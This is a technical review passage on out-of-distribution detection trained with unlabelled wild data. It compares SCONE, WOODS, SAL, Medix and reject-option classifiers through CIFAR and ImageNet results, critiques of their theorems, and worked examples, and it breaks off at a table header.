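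The proposition does show that, with opposite outputs, a low ID energy forces the two classes apart, and that this gap withstands small changes to the input. This depends on a fixed L, because a network can otherwise meet a stricter margin by multiplying its outputs by ten, which also multiplies L by ten and changes no labels. The shifted inputs must also be very close to their own class. If the nearest ID inputs of different classes are a distance D apart, g has to change by more than 2Lδ between them, which is possible only if δ is below D/2. Copying the label of the nearest ID input would then also label every shifted input correctly.

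### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the main experiments, the wild data consisted of 40% CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and 10% outliers. The table shows the effect of the margin when the outliers are house numbers. The last column gives the share of images that the detector rejected in a separate wild sample.

| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, ID images | FPR95 | Wild data rejected |
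|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% | 58.49% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 94.88% | 2.56% | 57.53% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% | 55.54% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% | 17.30% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% | 16.23% |
| −50 | 84.56% | 94.83% | 19.24% | 16.20% |

A margin of −10 raises accuracy on noisy images by 32 points but accepts five times as many house numbers, and stricter margins accept even more. Bai and colleagues tested nothing between −2 and −10, so there may be a better compromise in that range. SCONE still beats the original classifier on both measures. That classifier's energy score accepted 35.59% of house numbers.

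The methods trained on wild data rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures when each measure is averaged over the five outlier collections from the WOODS experiments.

| Method | Mean accuracy, noisy images | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, energy score | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Energy-regularised | 31.1% | 8.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 41.3% | 12.2% |
| WOODS | 69.2% | 14.8% |
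| SCONE | 84.1% | 19.3% |

The trade-off also appears on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the outliers were photographs of plants. SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34%, while FPR95 rose from 10.50% to 27.13%.

SCONE's gains depend on the kind of shift. Bai and colleagues tried 19 kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the corrupted images rose by more than 15 points for six, including frosted-glass blur (38.22% to 69.32%), but changed by less than one point for eight. FPR95 got worse for all but one. With defocus blur it rose from 0.88% to 11.19%, while accuracy rose only from 94.76% to 94.86%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SCONE averaged 86.4% on the unfamiliar style, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training.

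### The share of shifted images

Bai and colleagues also varied the share of noisy images in the wild data, keeping 10% house numbers throughout.

| Shifted share π_c | WOODS accuracy, noisy images | SCONE accuracy, noisy images | WOODS FPR95 | SCONE FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44% | 76.52% | 1.18% | 1.60% |
| 0.1 | 73.65% | 78.27% | 1.47% | 10.61% |
| 0.2 | 65.55% | 80.70% | 2.19% | 9.97% |
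| 0.5 | 52.76% | 84.69% | 2.11% | 10.86% |
| 0.9 | 52.84% | 86.18% | 1.80% | 13.68% |

As the share of noisy images in the wild data grows, WOODS gets worse and SCONE gets better, but without noisy images the two are practically equal. Bai and colleagues give the margin in this comparison as −10. If that includes the first row, the margin alone barely helps with noisy images, and most of the improvement over the original classifier comes from training on unlabelled noisy images without learning to reject them. Proposition 3.1 does not explain this, because it concerns only the energies of ID inputs. The network's normalisation layers, which rescale features by their average and spread in each batch, may be adapting to the noise.

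A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues retrained SCONE and WOODS on CIFAR-10 with clean outliers, so the networks saw no shifted images in training. SCONE then labelled 78.80% of noisy images correctly and WOODS 80.14%, compared with 87.35% for their original classifier.

### Can unlabelled data tell the two shifts apart?

Bai and colleagues choose the margin η without labels. They train a network for each candidate margin, measure the share of a wild validation sample that each detector rejects, and pick the margin at which this share drops sharply. In the example above, the share falls from 55.54% at −2 to 17.30% at −10, so they choose −10. This procedure is more realistic than the one in WOODS, which used clean outliers for validation.

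But the drop shows only that a large group of wild images has moved to the accepted side, not whether they are familiar objects in bad conditions or new objects that resemble familiar ones. Swapping π_c·p_c with π_s·q in the mixture formula leaves w unchanged, so the two cannot be told apart even with unlimited unlabelled data. The method therefore has to assume that shifted inputs lie closer to ID data than outliers do.

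The kind of shift a picture represents sometimes depends on the dataset's list of classes rather than on the image itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that beaches and snow are classes in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, but may be only backgrounds in other collections.

*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) makes the required assumption explicit. It uses the same three-part mixture but replaces the constraints with a network that gives similar features to different crops and distortions of the same image, and to labelled images of the same class. In its worked example, the ID data are sketches of angels and tigers, the shifted data are paintings of them, and the outliers are pandas. Let s be the probability that a distortion changes an image's style but not its class, and d the probability that it changes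 the class but not the style. For one choice of weights, a classifier trained on the sketches labels every painting correctly if 9s/8 > d. If 9s/8 < d, paintings of angels and tigers get identical features, so no classifier can separate them.

On CIFAR-10 with texture images as outliers, Wang and Li's method reached an FPR95 of 12.05%, compared with 37.15% for SCONE, but its accuracy on noisy images was lower, at 81.40% compared with SCONE's 85.56%. With images of house numbers as outliers, it was better than SCONE on both measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the constraints, because Wang and Li also trained from scratch for 1,000 epochs and detected outliers by distance in feature space instead of energy.

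### Correct labels and accepted images

The accuracy figures include every noisy image, even those the detector would reject, and FPR95 compares outliers only with ordinary ID images, so neither measures how many noisy images the detector accepts. The share of wild data rejected gives a rough estimate. At η = 0 the detector rejected 58.49% of the wild sample. House numbers can account for at most 10 points of this, and ID images for 2 points if the detector rejects 5% of them. The remaining 46 points must be noisy images, so the detector rejected at least about 93% of them. At η = −10 it rejected at most 35% of them.

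Some benchmarks measure this directly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counted shifted images of known classes as ID and found that leading detectors performed much worse under this rule. Zhang and colleagues included the same test in OpenOOD v1.5, where a blurred dog should still count as a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of outliers without also rejecting many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

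Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept all shifted images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a detector should reject inputs on which the classifier is unreliable. Frosted-glass blur is a reasonable example, because even after SCONE training the network mislabels nearly a third of these images, so an operator may prefer to send them to a person.

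### Is the trade-off avoidable?

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for detectors that use class probabilities:

classification loss on shifted data ≥ C − √(2(R − log K)) − 2d,

where R is the average loss that rewards equal class probabilities on outliers, K is the number of classes, and C is a constant. Here d measures how differently the candidate networks can treat shifted images and outliers. Better detection brings R down towards its minimum of log K, which raises the bound. The bound matters only if d is small, and the paper gives no values of C or d for a real network.

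The paper's experiments suggest that part of the trade-off is avoidable. With a very small weight on energy-regularised training, FPR95 fell from 20.57% to 14.69% while the error on noisy images stayed at about 9.5%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced FPR95 to 6.11% but raised the error to 24.38%.

They propose a method that leaves the class probabilities on outliers unchanged and records unfamiliarity in the total of the network's outputs. The network outputs a positive number for each class, and each class's probability is its number divided by the total. With ten classes, one output of 910 and nine of 10 give the first class a probability of 91%. One output of 91 and nine of 1 give the same probability, but the smaller total indicates less certainty about it. With clean outliers and CIFAR-10, the method labelled 88.01% of noisy images correctly and had an FPR95 of 5.89%, better than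 SCONE on both.

This protects the labels but does not solve the problem of wild data. If the training outliers included noisy images, the method would learn to mark those as unfamiliar too, and the detector would reject them even though they would still be labeled correctly.

### Adding a few labels

Human annotators can supply the missing information. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, rank wild images by how far their gradients (the changes they would make to the classifier in training) deviate from those of ID images. An annotator then gives each top-ranked image a known class or marks it as an outlier. In one experiment, the top 100 contained 57 noisy CIFAR-10 images, 43 textures and no ordinary ID images, so the annotator still had to separate the known classes from the outliers.

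With texture images as outliers, 100 labels were enough to beat SCONE.

| Method | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE, no wild labels | 85.56% | 37.15% |
| 100 labels | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| 500 labels | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 labels | 90.31% | 4.91% |
| 2,000 labels | 91.09% | 3.60% |

Labelling 1,000 images chosen at random gave 89.22% and 9.45%, so most of the improvement comes from the labels rather than the ranking. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) directs the annotator to the region where shifted images and outliers are about equally common, and reports that a few hundred labels are enough to outperform methods without human help on both tasks. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to wild data that change over time, where a margin chosen on earlier images may no longer fit.

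## SAL and Medix, 2024 and 2025: filtering outliers first and dropping the constraints

WOODS and SCONE train on every wild input and use constraints to stop the network from rejecting the ID inputs among them. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method, SAL ("Separate And Learn"), for the WOODS setting, in which wild data contain only ID inputs and outliers. SAL first picks out the wild inputs that are probably outliers, then trains an ordinary two-class detector to tell these candidates from labelled ID data, without constraints or multipliers.

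### How SAL picks out likely outliers

SAL scores each wild input by the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for each of the classifier's weights. The filter works in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on labelled ID data and average the gradients of the loss over these data. This average is the reference gradient ḡ.
2. Compute a gradient g(x) for each wild input, with the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtract ḡ.
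3. Find the direction v along which these differences are largest, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
4. Give each wild input the score s(x) = ((g(x) − ḡ)·v)², and keep the inputs with scores above a threshold T as candidate outliers.

A minority of outliers can determine v if their gradients are large. Suppose that outliers make up 10% of wild data (π = 0.1), that ID differences have length 1, and that outlier differences have length 5 and all point the same way. Along that direction, outliers contribute 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 to the average squared projection, and ID inputs contribute at most 0.9. At π = 0.01, outliers contribute only 0.25, so v may align with the ID differences instead.

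The score depends heavily on how confident the classifier is. In a two-class problem, if two inputs have the same features but largest class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6, the first input's gradient is 40 times smaller, because the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and 1. If the reference gradient is close to zero, the first input's score is 1,600 times smaller. An outlier that the classifier labels confidently is therefore accepted as ID. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in scores based on class outputs.

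The second stage can make up for some of these misses, because a detector trained on the outliers the filter caught may detect others of the same kind. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the mean FPR95 was 33.58% with the filter score alone and 1.88% with the trained detector.

### Where the error budget returns

Du and colleagues suggest choosing T so that a large share of labelled ID inputs, such as 95%, score below it. At 95%, the filter has a false-rejection budget of 5%. This limits how many ID inputs in the wild data get the wrong label, but not how many ID inputs the finished detector will reject.

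The detector minimises

mean rejection loss on ID inputs + mean acceptance loss on candidate outliers,

with a sigmoid loss for both terms. Du and colleagues multiply this sum by 10 and add the ordinary classification loss. If error counts replace the sigmoid losses and the filter is perfect, the sum is a + b, the false-rejection rate plus the outlier-acceptance rate. For the two bell curves, the detector that minimises this sum rejects 16% of ID inputs, whatever budget the operator had in mind.

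The WOODS constraint limits false rejections in advance, but the published settings allow up to 20% of ID training inputs to be rejected. A SAL detector whose two losses add up to 0.10 satisfies the same 20% limit, because it uses the same sigmoid loss. However, SAL's training does not increase the penalty on false rejections when they exceed a target. As with WOODS, an operator can reset the threshold after training with fresh ID data.

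### How filter mistakes become label noise

Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors with CIFAR-100 as ID data and texture images as outliers. The table applies their error rates to 10,000 wild inputs.

| Outlier share π | ID inputs flagged | Outliers flagged | ID share of candidates | Detector's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 295 of 9,500 | 315 of 500 | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 333 of 9,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 32% | 5.73% |
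| 0.2 | 360 of 8,000 | 1,560 of 2,000 | 19% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 235 of 5,000 | 4,000 of 5,000 | 6% | 5.64% |

At π = 0.1, the filter flags only 3.7% of ID inputs, but they make up nearly a third of the candidates because ID inputs are nine times as common as outliers. At π = 0.05, almost half of the candidates are mislabeled ID inputs. If the filter used its full 5% budget and caught the same outliers, ID inputs would make up 39% of the candidates at π = 0.1 and 60% at π = 0.05.

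Yet the FPR95 barely changes. Part of the explanation is that a sum of two equally weighted errors tolerates random label noise. If a share ρ of the candidates were a random sample of ID inputs, and the rest a random sample of outliers, the training objective would be

a + (1 − ρ)b + ρ(1 − a) = (1 − ρ)(a + b) + ρ.

The same detector minimises this objective for every ρ below 1. With unlimited data, an engineer could skip the filter and train on the whole wild mixture, where ρ is 0.9. The filter helps because data are limited. If two detectors differ by 0.10 in a + b, their objectives differ by only 0.01 at ρ = 0.9, but by 0.068 at ρ = 0.32. Filtering reduces the 1/π penalty for using wild data from a factor of 10 to about 1.5.

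But the mislabelled inputs are the ID inputs with unusual gradients, often images the classifier is unsure about, rather than a random sample. At π = 0.1 they make up 3.7% of ID data but 32% of the candidates. A flexible detector would learn to reject them. WOODS avoids this bias because it trains on unfiltered wild data.

FPR95 may not reveal the harm done when SAL trained the detector to reject 3.7% of ID inputs, because the metric's threshold rejects 5% of them anyway. An operator with a 1% budget would have to accept most of that 3.7%, along with any outliers that look less suspicious. Du and colleagues give no error rates at budgets below 5%.

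### What the SAL theorems guarantee

Du and colleagues bound both kinds of filter error. With m ID inputs, n wild inputs and d weights in the classifier, the following holds with probability at least 0.9:

- share of wild ID inputs flagged ≤ 8κR\*/T + terms of order √(d/m)/T and √(d/((1 − π)n))/T,
- share of outliers missed ≤ max(0, 1 − G/π)/(1 − T/M) + sampling terms that contain the factor 1/π.

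R\* is the lowest mean classification loss that any weights can reach on the ID distribution, κ is an upper bound on how fast the gradients change with the weights, and M is the highest possible score. G equals 0.98η²ζ² − 8κR\*, where η is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded, the loss is smooth and the samples are large. It also assumes that for every classifier with a low enough loss, the mean gradients on wild data and ID data differ by more than ζ.

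The mixture identity implies that the distance between the mean gradients of wild and ID data is π times the distance between those of outliers and ID data, so the assumption is harder to meet when outliers are rare. Du and colleagues require ζ to be at least 1.011√π, even if R\* is zero. The mean outlier gradient must then differ from the mean ID gradient by more than 1.011/√π, which is 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 10.1 at π = 0.01.

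The first bound follows from Markov's inequality. If ID inputs in the wild data have a mean score of 0.1, at most 10% of them can score above 1. To make the bound small, Du and colleagues treat R\* as almost zero, arguing that large networks can fit their data. But R\* is a loss on new inputs, and their CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels about a quarter of test images, so its loss there is at least 0.18. The best possible weights might give a lower loss, but nobody has shown that it would be close to zero.

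The second bound is too optimistic. Its main term is zero when G exceeds π, and Du and colleagues conclude from their measurements that this condition is easy to meet. At π = 0.5, they found a ζ of 2.49, when only 0.71 was needed if R\* is ignored. The filter still missed 20% of outliers at that setting, and 30% at π = 0.1. Sampling error could account for some of this, but the proof also has a mistake. It divides the scores by M to put them between 0 and 1, but doesn't divide the lower bound on their mean.

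After this correction, the main term becomes (M − μ)/(M − T), where μ is the mean score of the outliers. It is zero only if every outlier has the highest possible score. For example, if M is 10, T is 1 and μ is 4, the filter may miss up to 67% of outliers, while the printed formula gives zero. The correction matters when M is above 1, and the measured ζ implies that M is at least 3.

A third theorem covers the detector. Let δ be the main term of the second bound and B the largest possible detection loss. With probability at least 0.89, the detector's summed loss is at most

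best possible sum + 3.5Bδ/(1 − δ) + 9(1 − π)BκR\*/(π(1 − δ)T) + sampling terms.

The mistake in δ carries over to this result. Even without it, the theorem would limit only the sum, so all of the excess could be false rejections. The sampling terms are also large, since √(d/m) is above 1 for any network with more weights than labelled images, and the experiments use 25,000 labelled images. As with WOODS, the theory explains why the method might work but gives no usable limit for the trained network.

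### From 7.80% to 1.88% on CIFAR-100

Du and colleagues report a mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 of 1.88% for SAL, compared with 7.80% for WOODS. They follow the design of the main WOODS experiments, with the same data split, outlier share and outlier collections. For four of the collections, 70% of the images are available for the wild data and the rest serve as test outliers. The house-number collection comes with its own training and test sets.

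The 7.80% figure is for WOODS-alt, the variant with a small separate detection network. The averages for WOODS-alt, outlier exposure and energy-regularised training are identical to those Katz-Samuels and colleagues published, so Du and colleagues probably copied them. WOODS-alt is the fairer comparison for SAL because it was the stronger variant and SAL also adds a separate output for detection.

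About 88% of the improvement comes from the places collection, where FPR95 fell from 29.58% to 3.53%. On textures it fell from 9.12% to 5.73%, and on the other three collections both methods accepted fewer than 0.2% of outliers. SAL's classification accuracy was 73.71%, compared with 75.22% for WOODS. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to training on only 25,000 labelled images, but WOODS used the same number.

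The tuning is harder to compare. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose some WOODS settings using clean outliers. SAL can set its filter threshold from ID data alone, which helps in deployment, but Du and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weight of 10 on the detection loss.

SAL's lead also appears in other tests. On a different network, ResNet-34, the mean FPR95 was 1.61% for SAL and 8.32% for WOODS. A harder test used 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes as ID data and the other 50 as outliers, and SAL reduced FPR95 from 41.28% to 29.71%. In a test with CIFAR-10 as ID data, random web images in the wild data, and test outliers from the five usual collections, average FPR95 was 7.5% for SAL and 9.6% for WOODS. WOODS had a slightly higher average AUROC in that test, 97.9% to SAL's 97.5%.

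Much of this success comes from the choice of filter. When Du and colleagues replaced only SAL's score with GradNorm, an earlier score based on the overall size of the gradient, the mean FPR95 rose from 1.88% to 23.84%, worse than both WOODS and outlier exposure. Using random labels for the wild inputs instead of predicted ones raised it to 57.39%. Dropping the constraints therefore works well only if the filter finds a reasonably clean set of outliers.

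### Medix: medians instead of projections

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's second stage but changes the filter. The paper cites VLMGuard (2024) as a method with an explicit outlier filter. VLMGuard uses unlabelled data to defend vision-language models, which process images and text together, against malicious prompts.

Medix starts from the same reference gradient and the same gradients of wild inputs. For each weight, it takes the median of the gradients over all wild inputs, then measures the distance between this list of medians and the reference gradient. The distance grows as the wild data includes more outliers. Medix therefore calculates how much removing each input individually would reduce the distance, removes the k inputs that would reduce it most, and repeats. It stops when removing any single input would reduce the distance by no more than a tolerance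 ε, or after a maximum number of rounds.

A median is insensitive to extreme values, but it also discards information. Suppose five inputs have gradients of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 50 for one weight, and the reference is 0. The median is 1, and removing either the input at 50 or the input at 2 lowers it to 0.5. For each weight, the filter can use only which side of the median an input lies on, so it has to combine this information over many weights to recognise outliers.

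Medix has no error budget, even at the filter, because neither k nor ε limits the share of ID inputs that it removes. Abbas and colleagues tried values of k from 4,000 to 20,000. Filtering about 15,000 wild images took 75 to 91 minutes on an Nvidia A100. If 10% of these images were outliers, a first step with k = 4,000 would remove at most 1,500 outliers and at least 2,500 ID images, so at least 62.5% of the candidates would have the wrong label. An operator would need a much smaller k, and would need some idea of π to choose it.

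Abbas and colleagues prove two bounds for an ideal filter, and acknowledge that their step-by-step algorithm only approximates it. The ideal filter somehow knows how many wild inputs are ID, and keeps the subset of that size whose median gradient is closest to the reference. Apart from sampling error, the bounds are

- share of ID inputs removed ≤ π/(1 − π),
- share of outliers kept ≤ (1 − π)/(2π) + a term that shrinks as outlier gradients move away from ID gradients.

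The first bound follows from counting alone. With 1,000 outliers among 10,000 wild inputs, the filter removes 1,000 inputs. Even if all of them are ID, it has removed only 11% of ID inputs, which is the bound. Removing 1,000 inputs at random would lose about 10% of ID inputs. At π = 0.5 the first bound is 100%. The second bound does use the median, but it is at least 100% whenever π is at most one third, so it guarantees nothing at the outlier shares of 5% or 10% that matter most here. It falls only to 50% at π = 0.5, the largest share that the theorem covers.

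### Medix compared with SAL and WOODS

The main Medix experiments use the five outlier collections at π = 0.5, an easier setting than the 0.1 in SAL's main comparison. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as ID data.

| Method | Mean at π = 0.1 | Mean at π = 0.5 | Places at π = 0.5 | Textures at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.89% | 14.26% | 40.21% | 22.86% |
| WOODS | 7.80% | 6.74% | 21.87% | 9.95% |
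| Medix | not reported | 5.42% | 15.99% | 8.02% |
| SAL | 1.88% | 1.40% | 1.27% | 5.64% |

Abbas and colleagues leave SAL out of their tables, although they adopt its second stage. Their figures for outlier exposure and WOODS are identical to those Du and colleagues report at π = 0.5, so SAL's results from that comparison can be added. On average, SAL accepts about a quarter as many outliers as Medix. The two sets of results come from separate experiments, so the exact gap is uncertain, but they give no reason to prefer the median filter. Neither paper states which WOODS variant produced the figures at π = 0.5.

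Abbas and colleagues also chose k and ε to maximise outlier detection, which requires labelled outliers, and they do not describe a separate validation set. The settings mattered little on house numbers, where FPR95 stayed between 0.16% and 0.68% across the three combinations they report.

Medix had mixed results against WOODS in further experiments. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as ID data, Medix reduced FPR95 on places from 47.85% to 4.13%. With random web images in the wild data and house numbers as test outliers, its FPR95 was 41.29%, compared with 69.41% for WOODS. But on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, WOODS accepted 5.43% of textures while Medix accepted 7.53%, and both methods accepted almost no house numbers.

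Abbas and colleagues also tested a simple filter that flags wild inputs whose highest softmax probability is low, followed by the same two-class training. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, this method had an FPR95 of 55.54% on textures and 35.43% on house numbers, compared with 9.95% and 0.17% for WOODS. WOODS trains without first labeling wild inputs as outliers, so its detector is not affected by filtering mistakes.

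## Classifiers that may refuse: optimal rules with several constraints, 2023 to 2026

The detectors described so far try to reject only outliers. An operator may also want the system to refuse ID inputs that the classifier would probably mislabel, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. A classifier that can refuse inputs is called a selective classifier. It is judged by its error on the ID inputs it accepts, together with the two detection errors. The bound τ in WOODS applies instead to the error on all ID inputs, including those the detector then rejects.

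### The bounded model and its optimal rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, state the goal as a problem with two limits:

minimise the classification error on accepted ID inputs,

subject to ID acceptance ≥ 1 − α and outlier-acceptance rate ≤ γ.

The floor on ID acceptance is the familiar error budget, but the ceiling γ is new, since earlier methods minimised outlier acceptance instead of limiting it. The two limits can conflict. For the two bell curves, any detector with a 5% budget accepts at least 36% of outliers, so no rule can meet both that budget and a ceiling of 20%.

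Let c(x) be the probability that the system accepts x, and e(x) the probability that the classifier mislabels an ID input at x. The error on accepted ID inputs is

∫ e(x)p(x)c(x)dx / ∫ p(x)c(x)dx.

The classifier should choose the most probable class at every input, because this minimizes e(x) and affects neither limit. The remaining problem is to choose c.

There is always an optimal rule that accepts exactly a share 1 − α of ID inputs, the minimum allowed. If a rule accepts more, the operator can multiply all its acceptance probabilities by the same factor to reach that minimum. This shrinks the numerator and denominator of the error in proportion, so the error stays the same while the system accepts fewer outliers. Franc and colleagues claim that every optimal rule with a non-zero error accepts exactly the minimum. This is wrong because the scaling leaves the error unchanged, but their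 method needs only one rule that does. Fixing the accepted share at 1 − α fixes the denominator, so the task is to minimise the numerator.

The rest of the argument resembles the proof of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Suppose that a rule c\* accepts x when

e(x) + μL(x) < t

and rejects it when the sum is above t, where L is the likelihood ratio and μ is zero or more. Suppose also that c\* meets both limits exactly. For any rival c with the same ID acceptance, consider the product

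(c\*(x) − c(x)) × (e(x) + μL(x) − t) × p(x).

This product is never positive, because c\* is 1 where the middle factor is negative and 0 where it is positive. Its integral is the difference between the two numerators, plus μ times the difference in outlier acceptance, minus t times the difference in ID acceptance. The difference in ID acceptance is zero. The difference in outlier acceptance is zero or more, because c\* reaches the ceiling on outlier acceptance and the rival cannot exceed it. Since the integral cannot be positive, the numerator of c\* cannot be larger than the rival's.

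The weight μ sets how much classification error the system allows in order to avoid outliers. If the ceiling has no effect, μ is 0 and the system's decision depends only on the expected classification error. Franc and colleagues also prove the converse, that suitable values of μ and t exist whenever the problem has a solution.

### Why neither score is enough

Suppose that inputs fall into four groups. The table shows how 100 ID inputs and 100 outliers are divided among them.

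| Group | ID inputs | Outliers | Classification error e | Likelihood ratio L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70 | 10 | 2% | 0.14 |
| Ambiguous | 10 | 5 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Unusual | 10 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Look-alike | 10 | 60 | 4% | 6 |

The look-alike group contains inputs that the classifier labels confidently, although most of them are outliers if the two kinds are equally common. The operator wants to accept at least 80% of ID inputs and at most 35% of outliers. With c₁ to c₄ as the acceptance probabilities of the four groups, this is a linear program:

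minimise 1.4c₁ + 4c₂ + c₃ + 0.4c₄,

subject to 70c₁ + 10c₂ + 10c₃ + 10c₄ = 80 and 10c₁ + 5c₂ + 25c₃ + 60c₄ ≤ 35,

with every probability between 0 and 1. The objective counts the mislabelled ID inputs among those accepted. The table compares the solution with rules that use one score.

| Score | Groups accepted | Outliers accepted | Error on accepted ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e alone | Clear, look-alike | 70% | 2.3% |
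| L alone | Clear, ambiguous | 15% | 6.8% |
| e + 0.1L | Clear, unusual | 35% | 3.0% |

A rule that uses only the classification error exceeds the ceiling. A rule that uses only the likelihood ratio satisfies both limits but more than doubles the error, because it accepts the ambiguous group and leaves more than half of the outlier allowance unused. With μ = 0.1, the four groups score 0.03, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.64 in the order of the first table, so any threshold between 0.35 and 0.45 gives the best rule.

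If the operator lowers the ceiling to 20%, the solution is to accept all clear inputs, 75% of ambiguous ones and 25% of unusual ones. The error rises to 5.8%. At the matching weight, μ = 0.15, the ambiguous and unusual groups both score exactly 0.475, which is also the threshold. A single acceptance probability for all tied inputs would not work, because it would have to be 50% to reach the ID floor, and the system would then accept 25% of outliers, which is above the ceiling.

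The basic lemma, by contrast, needs only one probability for all ties. Franc and colleagues show how to choose the probabilities when all inputs tie. The system accepts inputs whose likelihood ratio lies within an interval and decides at random only at the interval's two ends, which are 0.5 and 2.5 in the example. As with the basic lemma, ties hardly matter when inputs vary continuously.

### What the combination gains in practice

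Franc and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated data with known densities. Three ID classes follow bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the outliers also cluster tightly around 3. With an ID floor of 70% and an outlier ceiling of 20%, the likelihood ratio alone gave an error of 15.7% on accepted ID inputs, and the best combination of the likelihood ratio and the expected classification error gave 13.3%. The expected classification error alone could not meet both limits. The likelihood ratio and the combination had the same AUROC, 0.88, so comparing them by AUROC would not have shown the difference in error.

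On photographs, the improvement was tiny. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and an ID floor of 80%, the softmax baseline had an error of 0.676%. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training images had 0.665%, and the two combined had 0.652%, which is better than the distance detector alone by about one image in 8,000. The weight and threshold are also chosen on the same sample used for evaluation. Since the weight can be set to ignore either score, the combination can hardly do worse than either one alone. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence of a practical gain.

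### Costs instead of limits

An operator can also put a price on each mistake. Let c_err be the price of mislabelling an accepted ID input, c_in the price of rejecting an ID input, and c_out the price of accepting an outlier. At input x, accepting costs c_err·e(x)p(x) + c_out·q(x), and rejecting costs c_in·p(x). Dividing by p(x) shows that the system should reject when

c_err·e(x) + c_out·L(x) > c_in.

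Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues derive this rule in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), and Franc and colleagues have an equivalent one in which the outlier share appears separately. If c_out is zero, the system rejects when the expected error is too high, a rule that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. If c_err is zero, the decision depends only on the likelihood ratio, as in the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

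Dividing by c_err gives the bounded model's rule, with μ = c_out/c_err and t = c_in/c_err. In the four-group example with a 35% ceiling, penalties of 10 for a mislabelled input, 4 for a rejected ID input and 1 for an accepted outlier give μ = 0.1 and t = 0.4, so the decisions are the same.

Limits and penalties are not equivalent when there are ties. With a 20% ceiling, the matching penalties make accepting and rejecting equally good for both the ambiguous and the unusual group. An operator who uses only the penalties could accept both groups in full, along with 40% of outliers, or reject both and fall short of the ID floor. The limits are needed to determine the probabilities of 75% and 25%.

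In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues combine the two approaches by setting a relative penalty for accepting an outlier and limiting the share of all inputs that the system may reject. This suits a hospital whose doctors can review only a fixed number of cases, but it protects ID inputs less directly. If 20% of inputs are outliers and the limit is 10%, the system has to accept at least half of the outliers, however easy they are to recognise.

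### Estimating the rule from wild data

The rule needs estimates of e(x) and L(x). Narasimhan and colleagues train one network for both, using labelled ID data and wild data:

1. The class outputs learn from the labelled data in the usual way. One minus the largest class probability estimates e(x).
2. An extra output s(x) learns to tell ID data from wild data. After ideal training, exp(−s(x)) equals the wild-to-ID ratio, (1 − π) + πL(x).
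3. The method estimates 1 − π by averaging exp(−s(x)) over inputs that are certainly not outliers, since L is zero there.
4. Subtracting 1 − π from the ratio and dividing by π gives L(x), which goes into the rule together with e(x).

The third step needs inputs that outliers never resemble. Narasimhan and colleagues instead used a random subset of ID images. The ID density cancels when the wild-to-ID ratio is averaged over all ID inputs, so the average is 1 whenever outliers occur only where ID inputs also occur. For the two bell curves with 10% outliers, the method would therefore estimate an outlier share of zero, and the fourth step would divide by zero. The estimate is good only if outliers barely overlap with ID data.

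A wrong π does no harm if the operator tunes μ and t afterwards, since it only shifts and rescales the estimate of L. But the operator needs π to check a ceiling on outlier acceptance from wild data. Suppose the system accepts 80% of ID inputs and the ceiling is 35%. If the operator believes that π is 0.1, they will let the system accept up to 75.5% of wild data. If π is really 0.2, a system at that limit accepts 57.5% of outliers. WOODS avoids this problem by minimising outlier acceptance instead of setting a ceiling on it.

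Adding two scores also requires their scales to be comparable, while thresholding one score requires only that it rank inputs well. A score that ranks inputs perfectly but runs from 0 to 1,000 would outweigh the other in the sum. Narasimhan and colleagues bound the excess risk of their rule by the average errors in the estimated class probabilities and in the estimated probability that an input is ID. The bound guarantees little for their second method, which uses no wild data and replaces the density ratio with an existing outlier score.

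They tested both methods with CIFAR-100 as ID data and measured the area under a curve that plots the weighted error on accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. An accepted outlier counts three times as much as a mislabelled ID image, and half of the test images are outliers. The table shows the average area, where lower is better, over outlier sets of house numbers, places, textures and two versions of LSUN.

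| Method | Familiar outliers | Unfamiliar outliers |
|---|---|---|
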